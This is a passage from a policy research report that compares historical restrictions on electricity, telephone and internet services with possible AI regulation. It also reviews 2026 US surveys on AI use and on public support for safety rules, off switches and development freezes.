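The collapse of Insull's holding companies in 1932 brought these practices to wide attention. Time called the power business the "prime bad boy" of American industry in the eyes of the public and Congress. By mid-1935 the FTC had examined 21 holding companies with combined assets of $4.7 billion, and concluded that they had so far done the public more harm than good. It recommended, in order, taxing them, direct prohibitions, and federal licensing. The FTC said strict regulation was all the more necessary if Congress did not think it feasible to abolish the system.

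Congress adopted a forceful version of this advice in the Public Utility Act, which became law on August 26, 1935. Its first part, the Public Utility Holding Company Act, required holding companies to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission and, with some exceptions, to shrink to a single connected system of utilities. The second part gave the Federal Power Commission authority over interstate wholesale electricity sales, according to *Federal Power Commission*, a short account of the agency's powers. The breakup took years of litigation and sales, and the power stations kept running while their ownership changed.

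This is the best evidence from electricity against a broad version of the main hypothesis. The industry was far more important to daily life than in 1889 and had spent years telling the public so, but it still lost. The public's need for power did not protect the companies that sold it, because customers had no reason to fear that breaking up a distant parent company would cut off their electricity, and many could hope for lower bills.

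The act does not prove the rival hypothesis, however. Congress passed it during the Great Depression, after investors had lost fortunes, and might have done much the same to a less essential industry that had behaved as badly. Holding companies were also unusually easy to break up without interrupting the electricity supply. A holding company, the FTC wrote, "performs no producing function", so the government could remove it and leave the power station untouched. AI developers, by contrast, train their models and often run them too. Forcing a developer to sell its shares in other businesses would leave its chatbot online, but breaking up the developer itself might interrupt the service.

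In May 1935, President Franklin Roosevelt created the Rural Electrification Administration to extend electricity to the countryside. About nine in ten American farms had no power from a utility, mostly because private companies saw little profit in running long lines to a few scattered customers. Congress gave the agency a firmer legal basis a year later. It made cheap loans, mainly to farmer-owned cooperatives, so that they could build the lines themselves.

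These farms had never had electricity, so they did not depend on it. But the government now treated power as something every household should have, so it set out to supply those who lacked it. Such a policy does not restrict the service or make it safer, and it makes later withdrawal harder because new users organize their work around the service.

### Pollution and the limits of utility law

Utility regulation made electricity widely available at controlled prices but did much less about how companies produced it. In *Public Utility for What?* (Cohen, 2026), Georgetown law professor Julie Cohen attributes this to the main tools of twentieth-century utility law, which were price controls and rules on access. These tools protected customers from unfair treatment and gave companies an adequate return, but left most decisions about fuel and system design to the companies.

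Those decisions can matter as much as price. The same grid can carry power from coal, nuclear reactors, dams or wind farms, and a city can draw its water from a nearby river or from a watershed hundreds of miles away. Customers notice little difference, but the choice matters a great deal to the people who live beside the coal plant or the shrinking river, who may not be customers.

Strict limits on power plants' pollution came from separate environmental laws, chiefly the Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act. Edison's first New York station started burning coal in 1882, and Congress did not pass the Clean Air Act in its modern form until 1970. By then few Americans could have managed without electricity, but their dependence did not prevent the government from imposing costly conditions on the companies that supplied it. The long delay is harder to interpret because scientific knowledge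 and public attitudes to pollution changed over the same period.

Cohen argues that utility law can also protect the companies that resist change. Some of the loudest opponents of cleaner energy and water conservation have been established suppliers whose legal arrangements were designed to secure steady, cheap inputs. Reformers who work within utility law tend to propose new prices or market rules because those are the tools available to them.

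Cohen applies this to the data that developers use to train AI. A law that guaranteed everyone a chatbot on fair terms could still leave the developer free to train it on any material. The same reasoning extends to safety, though that is not her main subject. Fair access to a model would not show whether it could help someone attack a water system. Utility status could even make a model harder to withdraw, because the company could have a legal duty to provide continuous service.

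New York's action against electric wires fits her account. The city used its general power to remove public nuisances, which are dangers that affect everyone, years before the state had a commission to regulate electricity prices. The rule that made the streets safe was not part of utility law, and it protected passers-by whether or not they bought electric light.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

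The major interventions in this history after 1889 all allowed the supply of electricity to continue. Governments capped prices, changed who owned the companies and limited chimney emissions. This fits the idea that dependence on a technology lets governments set conditions on its supply but prevents them from withdrawing it. There is little evidence for the second part of that idea, because nobody in 1935, for example, tried and failed to shut off a city's electricity. There may have been no safety reason to try, since engineers had found ways to make the wires reasonably safe.

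AI is spreading much faster than electricity, to which OpenAI's Sam Altman has compared it. The federal drive to connect farms began more than fifty years after Edison's first station opened, which gave states time to set up commissions and learn from their mistakes. Cohen notes that more than half of American adults already report using generative AI, only a few years after the first popular chatbots appeared. If dependence on AI grows as fast as its use, legislators will have less time to act while substitutes are still available.

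Electric companies also had to run wires through public streets, so a mayor could send workers to cut them. Once a company had an exclusive territory, though, cutting it off would have left its customers with no other supplier. By contrast, many AI services can run in data centers far from the government that wants to stop them, and their users can often switch to a rival. An order to withdraw one model may therefore disrupt users less than cutting off a local power company, but it may also be harder to enforce.

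The hazards also differ. A bare wire can kill anyone who touches it, and an inspector can find it. The danger was less well understood in 1889 than it seems today, since experts argued over whether any insulation could hold high-voltage current permanently, and leaking gas caused explosions in the new conduits. But the deaths were public and their cause was obvious, so Van Brunt could treat the wires as a nuisance without predicting anything. A regulator who fears that an AI model could help cause a catastrophe may have to act before anybody has died, based on tests that the developer disputes.

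Finally, electricity hardly changed as a product. Current from a new power station in 1935 did the same work as current from an old one, and a good rule on insulation stayed useful for decades. AI developers replace their models every few months, and each new model may have abilities that the old rules do not cover. Electricity therefore offers no real precedent for a freeze that keeps existing AI models in use but bans more capable ones.

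## Historical evidence: the telephone and the internet

The American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) ran most of the US telephone network until 1984, and for decades it argued that the network was too important for outsiders to interfere with. Regulators and courts eventually overruled it, so the harm it predicted can be compared with what happened. The internet later let companies ask millions of users, on a single day, to complain to their legislators, which neither AT&T nor the electric companies could do.

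### What "universal service" first meant

"Universal service" now refers to the policy goal of making a service available to everyone at an affordable price. Mueller (1997) argues in *Universal Service* that the phrase meant something else when AT&T's president, Theodore Vail, made it a slogan in 1907.

Bell's patents had expired in 1894, and thousands of independent telephone companies had since appeared alongside AT&T's group, the Bell System. Competing networks in the same city did not connect, so many businesses paid for two telephones to reach customers on both. Vail proposed "one system, one policy, universal service", in which every telephone could reach every other through one network under one management. He said little about making service available to everyone, and at the time the independents were doing more than AT&T to extend it to places that had none.

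Vail reasoned that a telephone becomes more valuable as it reaches more people. A single network of 10,000 telephones allows about 50 million pairs of subscribers to talk, while two separate networks of 5,000 allow about 25 million in total. Rival networks are also poor substitutes for each other, because each offers different people to call. Vail opposed making rivals connect their networks because he thought it unfair for a small company to share the benefit of AT&T's longer list of subscribers, and he expected technical confusion. He therefore favored a monopoly and accepted that the government would regulate its prices, much as Insull had accepted regulation of electricity prices.

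Many business users agreed with him. In 1905 New York's Merchants Association opposed a second telephone company because customers would have to choose between "half service or a double price". The independents replied that competition had made the telephone far more useful. In Indianapolis in 1898, a business paid $72 a year to reach 2,286 other subscribers. After a second company arrived, a business could subscribe to both for $94 and reach 21,000. Mueller adds that AT&T was partly to blame for the inconvenience, because it refused to connect with direct competitors until it had won support for a regulated monopoly.

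Reliance on the telephone led these users to ask for government involvement, as the rival hypothesis predicts, but the arrangement they favored protected the largest supplier.

The slogan came back in the 1970s with its present meaning. By then regulators were using long-distance revenue to pay for a growing share of the local network, which kept local bills low. Adjusted for inflation, the average household's monthly charge fell by about 40% between 1965 and 1980. New long-distance companies such as MCI did not have to contribute, so they could undercut AT&T. AT&T told Congress that the Communications Act of 1934 had called for a monopoly devoted to universal service, and that competition would endanger it. Mueller finds no such policy in the records of the act. He also estimates that about 80% of households already had a telephone by 1965, before the subsidies became large.

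In 1976 AT&T drafted a bill to protect its monopoly, but Congress did not pass it. Some legislators who had refused to support the bill later used AT&T's appeal to necessity to defend cheap local service. The appeal helped the subsidy for local service, whose beneficiaries could vote, much more than it helped AT&T.

### Outside equipment

AT&T also claimed that other companies' equipment would harm the network. From 1921 the Hush-A-Phone Corporation sold a cup that clipped onto a telephone to keep people nearby from overhearing calls. AT&T banned every attachment it had not supplied in its terms of service, and claimed the right to cut off customers who used one.

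In 1948 Hush-A-Phone complained to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephones and broadcasting. The FCC took seven years to dismiss the complaint. It accepted that the cup did no physical damage to AT&T's facilities, but called it "deleterious to the telephone system" because it could muffle the speaker's voice by up to 13 decibels, leaving as little as about a twentieth of the sound power. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned the decision in *Hush-a-phone Corporation v. United States of America* (1956). The judges pointed out that the muffling affected only the two people on the call, and that anyone could produce the same effect with a cupped hand. They held that customers could use their telephones in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental".

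The Carterfone, which linked telephone calls to two-way radios, was a more serious test. Its inventor, Thomas Carter, sold about 3,500 between 1959 and 1966. AT&T argued that it was responsible for the whole system and so needed absolute control over every part. It also warned that outside manufacturers would resist any improvement that made their devices obsolete. The FCC's hearing examiner found the Carterfone harmless, but would have kept a general ban on such devices because he feared "serious harm to the heart of the nation's communications network".

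The FCC's *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (1968) struck down the whole ban. The commissioners saw no evidence of a substantial risk of harm, and compared the network to a space probe, whose parts need not all come from one supplier. AT&T could still set reasonable technical standards and prohibit devices that caused actual harm. According to the economic historian Temin, the FCC had accepted weak arguments about such risks in the 1940s and 1950s. This changed when Bernard Strassburg, the official in charge, insisted that AT&T explain exactly how the Carterfone would damage its network.

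AT&T answered with new terms that let customers attach outside equipment through protective devices that it supplied. Opponents complained that it still banned all outside equipment for signaling to the network, harmful or not, as a later FCC order records. State regulators sided with AT&T, partly because they feared losing the revenue that held down local bills. In 1973 they studied 1,523 problem cases and concluded that customers' own equipment had reduced the quality of service. Five weeks later the FCC reviewed the same data and found no statistically meaningful difference between that equipment and AT&T's, according to History of Computer Communications' *The FCC, Jurisdictional Disputes and Direct Connection of CPE*. (CPE, or customer premises equipment, means the telephones and other devices in a home or office.)

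The danger was partly real. A battery-powered answering machine made by Phonemate could cause harm in some circumstances, so AT&T agreed to supply protective circuits, which Phonemate built into every machine. In 1975 the FCC applied this approach generally, allowing manufacturers to connect equipment directly if it met technical criteria. The criteria and procedures ran to 112 pages. In its *2000 biennial regulatory review of adopting technical criteria and approving terminal equipment* (2001), the agency handed the setting of standards and the approval of equipment to private bodies.

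In these disputes, the supplier of the essential service called for strict safety rules because the rules kept competitors out. The FCC responded to AT&T's claim of damage by asking how the damage would occur and then writing a standard to prevent it. A leading AI developer could make a similar argument for barring outsiders from testing or modifying its models.

### The break-up of AT&T

The government sued AT&T in 1949 to make it give up Western Electric, the subsidiary that manufactured its equipment. In 1952 the president of Bell Laboratories, AT&T's research arm, asked the defense secretary to help get the case suspended until the Korean War ended, but the attorney general refused. The next year a new defense secretary, Charles Wilson, wrote that separating Western Electric would be "contrary to the vital interests of the Nation". AT&T had prepared the letter for him, according to the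 U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *United States v. American Telephone & Telegraph Co* (1983).

The case ended in 1956 with a settlement that let AT&T keep Western Electric. This is one of the clearer cases in which a claim of indispensability succeeded, though Wilson's letter may not have decided the outcome. The new attorney general had already told AT&T's chief lawyer that "a way ought to be found to get rid of the case".

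A second lawsuit, begun in 1974, sought among other things to separate AT&T from its local telephone companies. The Defense Department objected again. In a 1981 study, it wrote that national security required a regulated monopoly with one manager for the whole network. In *United States v. American Tel. and Tel. Co* (1981), Judge Harold Greene examined how the study had been produced. The department had relied almost entirely on AT&T for the technical parts, nobody had made a serious effort to check them, and AT&T was the only company that had seen the draft and suggested changes. Greene admitted the study as evidence because the department had held the same opinion since at least 1956, but he gave it less weight than he would have given an independent one.

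AT&T settled in January 1982 and two years later gave up its 22 local companies, which became seven regional ones (Congressional Research Service, *Restructuring the U.S. Domestic Telephone Industry*, 1984). The settlement, set out in the court's *Modification of Final Judgment* (1982), addressed the military's worry by requiring the local companies to provide a single point of contact for national security and emergencies, and AT&T to keep supplying them with research, equipment and support until September 1987.

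Some of the predicted harm did occur. In *Learning to Live With Divestiture*, an essay written at the US Army War College, Rudigier (1985) reports that the military's waiting time for long-distance service rose from 30 days to 160. Defense officials had neither the staff nor the procedures to deal with dozens of suppliers. In April 1984 President Reagan ordered a joint center where government agencies and the main telephone companies could coordinate in a crisis, and it helped in more than forty cases in its first year. Rudigier expected competition to make military communications more robust, because calls could take more routes, but he warned that companies under pressure to cut costs would be less willing to pay for buildings strong enough to survive an attack. He wrote only 16 months after the break-up, too early to know how the network would fare in the long run.

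The results for households were mixed at first. By the end of 1986, local rates had risen by about $5 a month and long-distance rates had fallen by 30%, the FCC's chairman said in a news report reproduced by the Congressional Research Service (1987). The Consumer Federation of America calculated that residential customers' long-distance savings had not made up for their higher local rates.

The feared loss of universal service did not happen. Nearly 16 million more households had a telephone by 1996 than in late 1983, and the share of households with one had risen slightly, according to the FCC's *Trends in telephone service* (1996). AT&T's average revenue per minute of interstate calling fell from 32 cents to 18. *Telephone Penetration*, a study of 1984 to 1987, finds that ownership rose most in the groups where it had been lowest. Telephone subsidies for poorer households may have contributed.

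Unlike the electricity holding companies, AT&T itself ran the network that the court divided, yet people could still make calls throughout the breakup. The settlement allowed 18 months for the work and kept AT&T's engineers available for several years afterwards. A government might be able to break up an AI developer in the same way, but it would need similar preparation, and in an emergency it would not have time.

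### The internet before people depended on it

The Carterfone decision helped the early internet, because computers needed modems to send data over telephone lines. By the 1990s the US government's policy was to leave the internet mostly to private companies. In 1996 Congress protected websites from most liability for what their users post, and declared that it wanted the internet to remain "unfettered by Federal or State regulation". The Clinton administration's 1997 *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce* began from the principle that the private sector should lead.

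Fewer than one in five American households had internet access at home in 1997, so widespread dependence cannot explain the policy of light regulation. Officials wanted the new industry to grow and worried that premature rules would prevent that. If the policy worked as they intended, it helped create the dependence that came later. Similarly, a country where many people rely on AI and few rules restrict it may have had few rules before people came to rely on it.

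Congress still set some rules for the internet under this policy. In 1998 it required websites to get parents' consent before collecting personal data from children under 13, and it set up a procedure for removing material that infringes copyright. The courts imposed some of the restraint. In 1996 Congress passed a ban on indecent material online where children could see it, but the Supreme Court struck down the ban the following year in *Reno v. ACLU* because it restricted too much speech between adults.

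### Two rulings on access

As more of public life moved online, courts began to treat exclusion from the internet as a serious loss. In 2009 the French parliament passed a law against illegal copying of films and music. The law created an agency, HADOPI, that could warn subscribers and then suspend their internet access for two months to a year.

In June 2009, France's Constitutional Council, which reviews laws before they take effect, struck down the power to suspend internet access. The Declaration of the Rights of Man of 1789 protects the free communication of ideas, and the Council held that this freedom now included the freedom to use online services, because the internet had become widespread and important for taking part in democratic life. It concluded that an administrative agency could not take that freedom away. The Council also objected that subscribers would have had to prove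 their innocence.

The ruling blocked one way of withdrawing internet access from individuals, but did not forbid withdrawal itself. Within months, Parliament passed a second law that gave judges the power to withdraw access, and the Council accepted the main part of it. The penalty was rarely used. A court suspended one subscriber's access for 15 days in June 2013, and the government abolished the penalty the next month. The ruling also did not prohibit conditions on internet providers or oblige anyone to offer a particular service.

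In *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), the US Supreme Court considered a state law that made it a crime for registered sex offenders to use social networking sites that allowed children to join. Lester Packingham, a registered offender, was convicted after he thanked God on Facebook for the dismissal of a traffic ticket. All eight justices who took part voted to overturn the conviction. Justice Anthony Kennedy called social media "the modern public square" and wrote that the state could not bar people from it altogether to protect children.

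The Court left room for narrower laws, such as a ban on offenders contacting minors online. Three justices objected to Kennedy's sweeping language, which they feared would make it hard for states to keep dangerous people off any site. As in France, the government had shut particular people out of a whole medium. The ruling did not give anyone a right to have a particular platform stay open.

That distinction mattered in January 2025, when the US Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that could close TikTok, a video app with about 170 million American users. The justices accepted Congress's concern that China could obtain those users' data. Whether courts might recognize a right to AI is a separate question, but *Packingham* alone would give users little help against an order to withdraw one chatbot from everyone.

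### The blackout against SOPA

In 2011 members of Congress proposed the Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) and a similar Senate bill, the PROTECT IP Act. The bills would have let the Justice Department ask courts to order internet providers to block foreign sites devoted to piracy and search engines to stop listing them. Film studios and record companies supported the bills. Technology companies objected that they would have to police their users, and engineers warned that blocking sites in this way would weaken internet security.

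On January 18, 2012, the English Wikipedia replaced its articles for 24 hours with a dark page about the bills. Its volunteer editors had chosen this after a public discussion. Reddit also went dark, and Google covered its logo with a black bar and collected more than 4.5 million signatures. About 8 million people used Wikipedia's page to look up how to contact their representatives. The news organization ProPublica counted 80 supporters and 31 opponents of the bills in Congress on the day of the blackout, and 65 supporters and 101 opponents the day after. By January 20, those leading the bills in both chambers had postponed them, and Congress never passed them.

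The blackout let people feel a small part of the loss they were supposed to fear. But neither bill would have closed Wikipedia, so the protest was evidence of how much people valued the site, not of how much harm the bills would have done. The blackout probably ended the bills' chances of passing, but they were already losing support. The White House had criticized them four days earlier, and their sponsors had begun to back away from blocking sites.

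### TikTok

TikTok tried a similar appeal in March 2024, when the House of Representatives was considering a bill to ban the app unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold the American business. The app showed users a message urging them to call their representatives, and thousands did, many of them apparently teenagers. The calls seem to have backfired. Several members said the campaign demonstrated the influence they were worried about. A House committee approved the bill the same day by 50 votes to 0, and the full House passed it six days later by 352 to 65. President Biden signed a version of it in April.

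The law gave ByteDance until January 19, 2025. App stores and hosting companies that kept serving TikTok after that date risked fines of $5,000 per user, or $850 billion for 170 million users. TikTok closed its American service late on January 18. It returned about half a day later, after President-elect Donald Trump promised to delay enforcement, with a message to returning users that thanked him by name.

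The law allowed one extension of 90 days, and only if a sale was well under way. Trump instead ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law, and repeated the order several times over the following year. He had tried to ban TikTok in 2020, but by late 2024 he was saying he had "a warm spot" for the app and crediting it with helping him win young voters. In January 2026 ByteDance completed a deal that put the American service under a joint venture with mostly non-Chinese owners and left ByteDance with just under 20%.

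Congress passed the TikTok law despite users' protests, but President Trump declined to enforce it once it took effect. When Congress voted, the loss of the app was nine months away and would happen only if ByteDance refused to sell. By January 2025 the loss was immediate, and Trump could take credit for preventing it. Public support for a ban had also fallen in Pew Research Center polls, from 50% of American adults in March 2023 to 32% in the summer of 2024.

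TikTok did not have to be essential for this to happen. Instagram and YouTube offered similar videos, and hundreds of thousands of Americans joined another Chinese app, RedNote, within days. Trump may also have been motivated more by his own campaign and trade talks than by fear of angry users. Still, the threat of withdrawal eventually led to a change of ownership, much as the threat to turn off New York's lights in 1889 had helped to get the city's wires buried.

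### Australia's age limit

Australia restricted much larger services with less difficulty. In November 2024 its parliament passed a law requiring certain social media companies to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from holding accounts. The law took effect on December 10, 2025, and covers ten platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube. Companies that fail to comply risk fines of up to A$49.5 million, but children and their parents face no penalty.

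The companies and some of the affected teenagers objected. Two 15-year-olds backed by a campaign group challenged the law in Australia's High Court, as did Reddit. But in a YouGov poll just before the law passed, 77% of Australians supported the limit. Many parents wanted help keeping their children off social media, and the people who stood to lose their accounts were too young to vote.

In January 2026 the government announced that companies had deactivated or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. Australia has roughly 2.5 million children aged 8 to 15, so this is almost two accounts per child. The companies acted, but the figure doesn't show how many children stopped using social media, because a child can have several accounts, open a new one with a false age, borrow a parent's, or watch videos without logging in. It also doesn't measure children's wellbeing, which the law was meant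 to improve. To measure that, researchers must follow children for years and separate the law's effect from everything else that changes as they grow up.

Other governments copied Australia's policy before anyone knew whether it protected children. Denmark and Malaysia announced their own age limits before the Australian law took effect. France's National Assembly voted in January 2026 for a limit of 15, and Spain's prime minister announced plans for a limit of 16 the following week. The policy they copied was popular, and a government had already managed to introduce it.

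### Why some restrictions held

How much people needed the service does not explain these outcomes. The telephone was far more necessary in 1984 than TikTok was in 2025, yet AT&T lost its local companies and TikTok kept operating. Telephone customers never had to fear losing service, while TikTok's users saw the app disappear overnight. This supports a narrow form of the main hypothesis, that politicians find it hard to keep a service withdrawn when many voters feel the loss. It does not support the broader claim that people's need for a service protects its provider.

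It also mattered who lost access. Australia's limit applied to children, while the adults who elect the government kept their accounts, though some had to prove their age. North Carolina's ban applied to a group with even less political support, and a court stopped it. Constitutional rights may therefore protect unpopular minorities better than the general public's dependence on a service does.

Users had more influence when powerful organizations agreed with them. In 2012 Google, Wikipedia and many engineers joined users in opposing the same bills, and the bills' supporters could not easily dismiss them all. TikTok's American rivals, by contrast, stood to gain from a ban. An AI developer threatened with having to withdraw one model might similarly lack allies, but a freeze on the whole industry would give rival developers a shared reason to oppose it.

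Some of the restrictions survived because governments found milder ways to address the objections to them. The FCC replaced AT&T's ban on outside equipment with technical standards, and the 1982 settlement kept a single point of contact for military emergencies. These solutions took years and depended on officials who could say exactly what harm they were trying to prevent, which is harder when nobody knows what a new AI model can do.

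These cases cannot show how often dependence defeats a restriction. Journalists and historians remember them because millions of people protested, a famous company lost or a court announced a new principle. Restrictions that took effect quietly are missing, and so are proposals that officials dropped before the public heard of them. Two successes and two failures here therefore do not mean that half of all attempts succeed. Estimating a rate would require a list of all the restrictions that governments considered over some period, whatever their outcome.

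## Survey evidence: use of AI, reliance on it and support for rules

The main hypothesis predicts that heavy users of AI will be less willing than others to accept rules for it. Surveys offer a different check on this prediction because they include people who never sign a petition or call a legislator. Nearly all the surveys discussed here cover only the United States, and most date from 2026.

A poll can measure how much people use AI, how useful they find it, how much they feel they rely on it, or whether they would accept losing it. The same person can score high on one of these measures and low on another. A student may ask a chatbot for jokes every evening but hardly miss it if it closed, while a translator may use one twice a week for work she could no longer finish on time without it. The last two measures are close to perceived indispensability, but the large surveys of 2026 contain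 far more about use.

### How many people use AI

In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), a survey of 5,119 American adults in February 2026, 49% said they use chatbots like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot. About a quarter of adults used one every day, including the 12% of all adults who used one several times a day and the 4% who used one almost constantly.

In August 2024 the figure was 33%, but the question then counted anyone who had ever used a chatbot, including people who tried one once and gave up. The newer question covers only current use, so the true increase is probably larger than 16 points.

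Other organizations report quite different figures because they count different things. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* counts anyone who has used at least one major AI tool. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts people who used or interacted with AI in the past month, which could include reading an AI summary above search results. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) covers AI use in everyday personal activities.

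| Survey | Date | Any use | Daily or almost daily use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | February 2026 | 49% | 24% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June–July 2026 | 79% | 16% |
| Rutgers | July–August 2026 | 72% | 27% |
| NORC | November 2025 | 62% | 21% |

The Rutgers figures deserve less weight, because the researchers did not draw their sample at random.

AI use has generally grown. Daily personal use rose from 14% to 21% of adults between April and November 2025, according to NORC. In the two Annenberg surveys, however, the share using AI almost every day fell from 22% in the spring of 2026 to 16% in the summer. The drop was steepest among adults under 30, so summer vacations may explain part of it.

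Among people in the Pew Research Center survey who did not use chatbots, 60% gave lack of interest as a major reason, and about two-thirds said they were unlikely to use one within a year. Non-users would lose little directly if the government ordered a chatbot to be shut down, though they might depend on a business that uses one.

### The pace of AI and trust in government

In the same February survey, Pew Research Center asked for views on the pace of AI's advance. Sixty-three percent said AI was advancing "too quickly", 19% "at about the right pace" and 2% "too slowly", while 16% were not sure. Pew has no earlier results for this question, so the survey cannot show whether the share who say "too quickly" has grown.

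Seven months later the result was almost the same. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a September poll of 2,140 adults in which 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. The share saying too fast was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans. When YouGov (2026) asked a similar question in May, 71% said too fast.

These answers bear on a freeze, but they do not measure opposition to a withdrawal at all.

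National concern about AI has not fallen as chatbots have spread, as it might have if use made people more comfortable with AI. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) tracks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, to 52% the following summer. The next table shows the later results alongside Pew's figures for ChatGPT use. Before 2026, Pew asked whether people had ever used ChatGPT, and in 2026 it asked whether they ever use it.

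| Year | Use ChatGPT | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18% | 52% |
| 2024 | 23% | 51% |
| 2025 | 34% | 50% |
| 2026 | 44% | 52% |

The number of users more than doubled while average concern stayed level, so these averages provide no evidence that wider use has made the public as a whole less worried. They could hide opposite changes, with users becoming less worried and everyone else more worried.

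Confidence in the US government's ability to regulate AI has fallen slightly. When Pew Research Center asked how much confidence people had in the government "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence (AI) effectively", 67% said not too much or none, up from 62% in August 2024. The question doesn't measure support for regulation, because someone who wants strict rules but expects weak ones would give the same answer as someone who thinks officials are too incompetent to write any.

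The answers also seem to follow party politics. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report in *Americans and AI 2026* that over those 18 months, during which the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the share with low confidence fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rose by 20 points, to 74%, among Democrats. Use of chatbots can't explain the reversal, because almost equal shares of Republicans and Democrats use them.

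People do not trust AI companies much more. In the same survey, 59% had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, the same share as in 2024. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Culpepper and Thelen argued that a platform's political protection depends on its users' goodwill, and by that standard AI companies start from a weak position. However, users who distrust a company's leaders may still object to losing its product.

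Our World in Data compared five surveys in November 2026 and found more Americans negative than positive about AI in every one, so this general dislike does not depend on one pollster's wording. A 32-country Ipsos survey published in 2026 found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America more nervous. American results are therefore a poor guide to how voters in India or Brazil would react to a restriction.

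### Which restrictions people support

Large majorities of Americans support conditions on the supply of AI, even when pollsters mention a downside, which is usually slower development.

In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% opposed it. Vigers and Lall report a similar split from a Gallup survey in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*. Eighty percent wanted the government to keep rules for safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% wanted the fastest possible development even with fewer rules. In the same survey, 79% thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Many people evidently want both a US lead in AI and safety rules, but most chose the rules when asked to weigh them against faster development.

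Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) asked about specific powers, including federal authority to block a risky system. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) asked 1,007 likely voters about an off switch. The institute favors stronger regulation, so its choice of questions calls for some caution, but its results are similar to those of the other surveys.

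| Measure | Support | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing the results of safety tests | 89% | Verasight |
| Independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment | 89% | Verasight |
| Independent safety standards, even if development slows | 86% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| A guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems | 86% | AI Policy Institute |
| Federal authority to block a risky system | 80% | Verasight |

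Support is only slightly lower for a power to block than for disclosure. But people tend to agree with proposals that sound prudent, and an off switch imposes no burden until somebody uses it. None of these measures would take away a service that people already use.

Support for a freeze depends much more on the choices that the pollster offers. The Quinnipiac University Poll gave people four options for what AI companies should do. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until the systems' safety could be evaluated, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reports that people preferred slowing AI development to stopping it. But half of US adults favored a pause in the September poll that Frazier cites. All three polls indicate that the public wants slower development. They don't establish whether a majority would support a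 freeze, since some people who want a slowdown would accept a pause and others would not.

### Do heavy users want fewer rules?

The Pew survey is large enough to compare chatbot users with non-users. It included 2,605 users and 2,502 non-users, with a margin of error of 2.2 points for each group. But Gottfried and colleagues break down views on AI's pace and regulation by age, sex, race or party, not by chatbot use.

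Comparing age groups gives indirect evidence on whether using AI makes people content with its pace. Sixty-six percent of adults under 30 use chatbots, against 23% of those aged 65 and over, yet between 61% and 65% of every age group say AI is moving too fast. If use made people content with the pace, that share should be much lower among the young. Adults under 30 are also the most pessimistic, with 48% expecting AI to harm society over the next 20 years, compared with 35% of the oldest group. Young and old people differ in many other ways, such as their exposure to a difficult job market, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of use.

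The Annenberg Public Policy Center compared AI users with non-users. It surveyed 1,330 American adults in February and March 2026 and 1,320 in June and July, and most people took part both times. It grouped them by how often they had used or interacted with AI in the past month. Non-users had never done so, light users had done so between once and "a few times", and heavy users had done so "many times" or almost every day. It also asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI.

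| Group, June–July 2026 | Too little | About right | Too much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-users | 71% | 15% | 13% |
| Light users | 70% | 21% | 8% |
| Heavy users | 63% | 29% | 6% |

Heavy users were less likely than others to want more regulation, as the main hypothesis predicts, but nearly two-thirds of them still did. They were more satisfied with the present level of regulation, and they were also the least likely to say that the government had gone too far.

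The 8-point difference between non-users and heavy users could be due to chance, since its margin of error is about 9 points given the group sizes and the survey's weighting. In the spring survey, though, the difference between heavy users (60%) and light users (70%) exceeded the margin of error, and the overall pattern was similar. There is probably a real but modest difference. Party made a much larger difference, with 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans saying in the summer that the government had done too little.

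Use was much more closely associated with optimism. Among heavy users, 29% expected AI's effect on the country to be negative, compared with 54% of non-users. This gap of 25 points compares with only 8 points on regulation. Many people who are optimistic about AI also want rules. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026), which covers the spring survey, reports that 43% of people who expected a "very positive" effect still said the government had done too little.

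According to Rutgers, daily users of AI were also almost as likely as adults overall to describe themselves as worried about it (48% versus 50%).

In the summer, heavy AI users were almost as likely as non-users to oppose new data centers in their area (60% compared with 64%). People object to data centers for reasons unrelated to chatbots, such as electricity bills and noise. Still, regular use of AI evidently does not persuade most people to support more data centers near them.

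None of these comparisons adjusts for age, income or politics. Party is unlikely to distort the Annenberg comparison much, because 33% of Democrats and 34% of Republicans were heavy users. Age probably matters little, since the share answering "too little" varied only from 64% to 74% between age groups. Income could matter more, because chatbot use in the Pew survey runs from 41% of lower-income adults to 66% of upper-income adults, and richer people may want less regulation for other reasons.

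Statisticians can adjust for such differences with a regression, which estimates how much an answer varies with one trait while holding others constant. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe did this in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), using a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans. Among people with experience in computer science or programming, 58% supported developing AI, compared with 31% of those without it, and the difference remained after adjusting for other characteristics. Yet 82% of all respondents agreed that AI or robots need careful management. The study predates chatbots and measures technical experience instead of reliance, but it too found that people can support both developing AI and controlling it.

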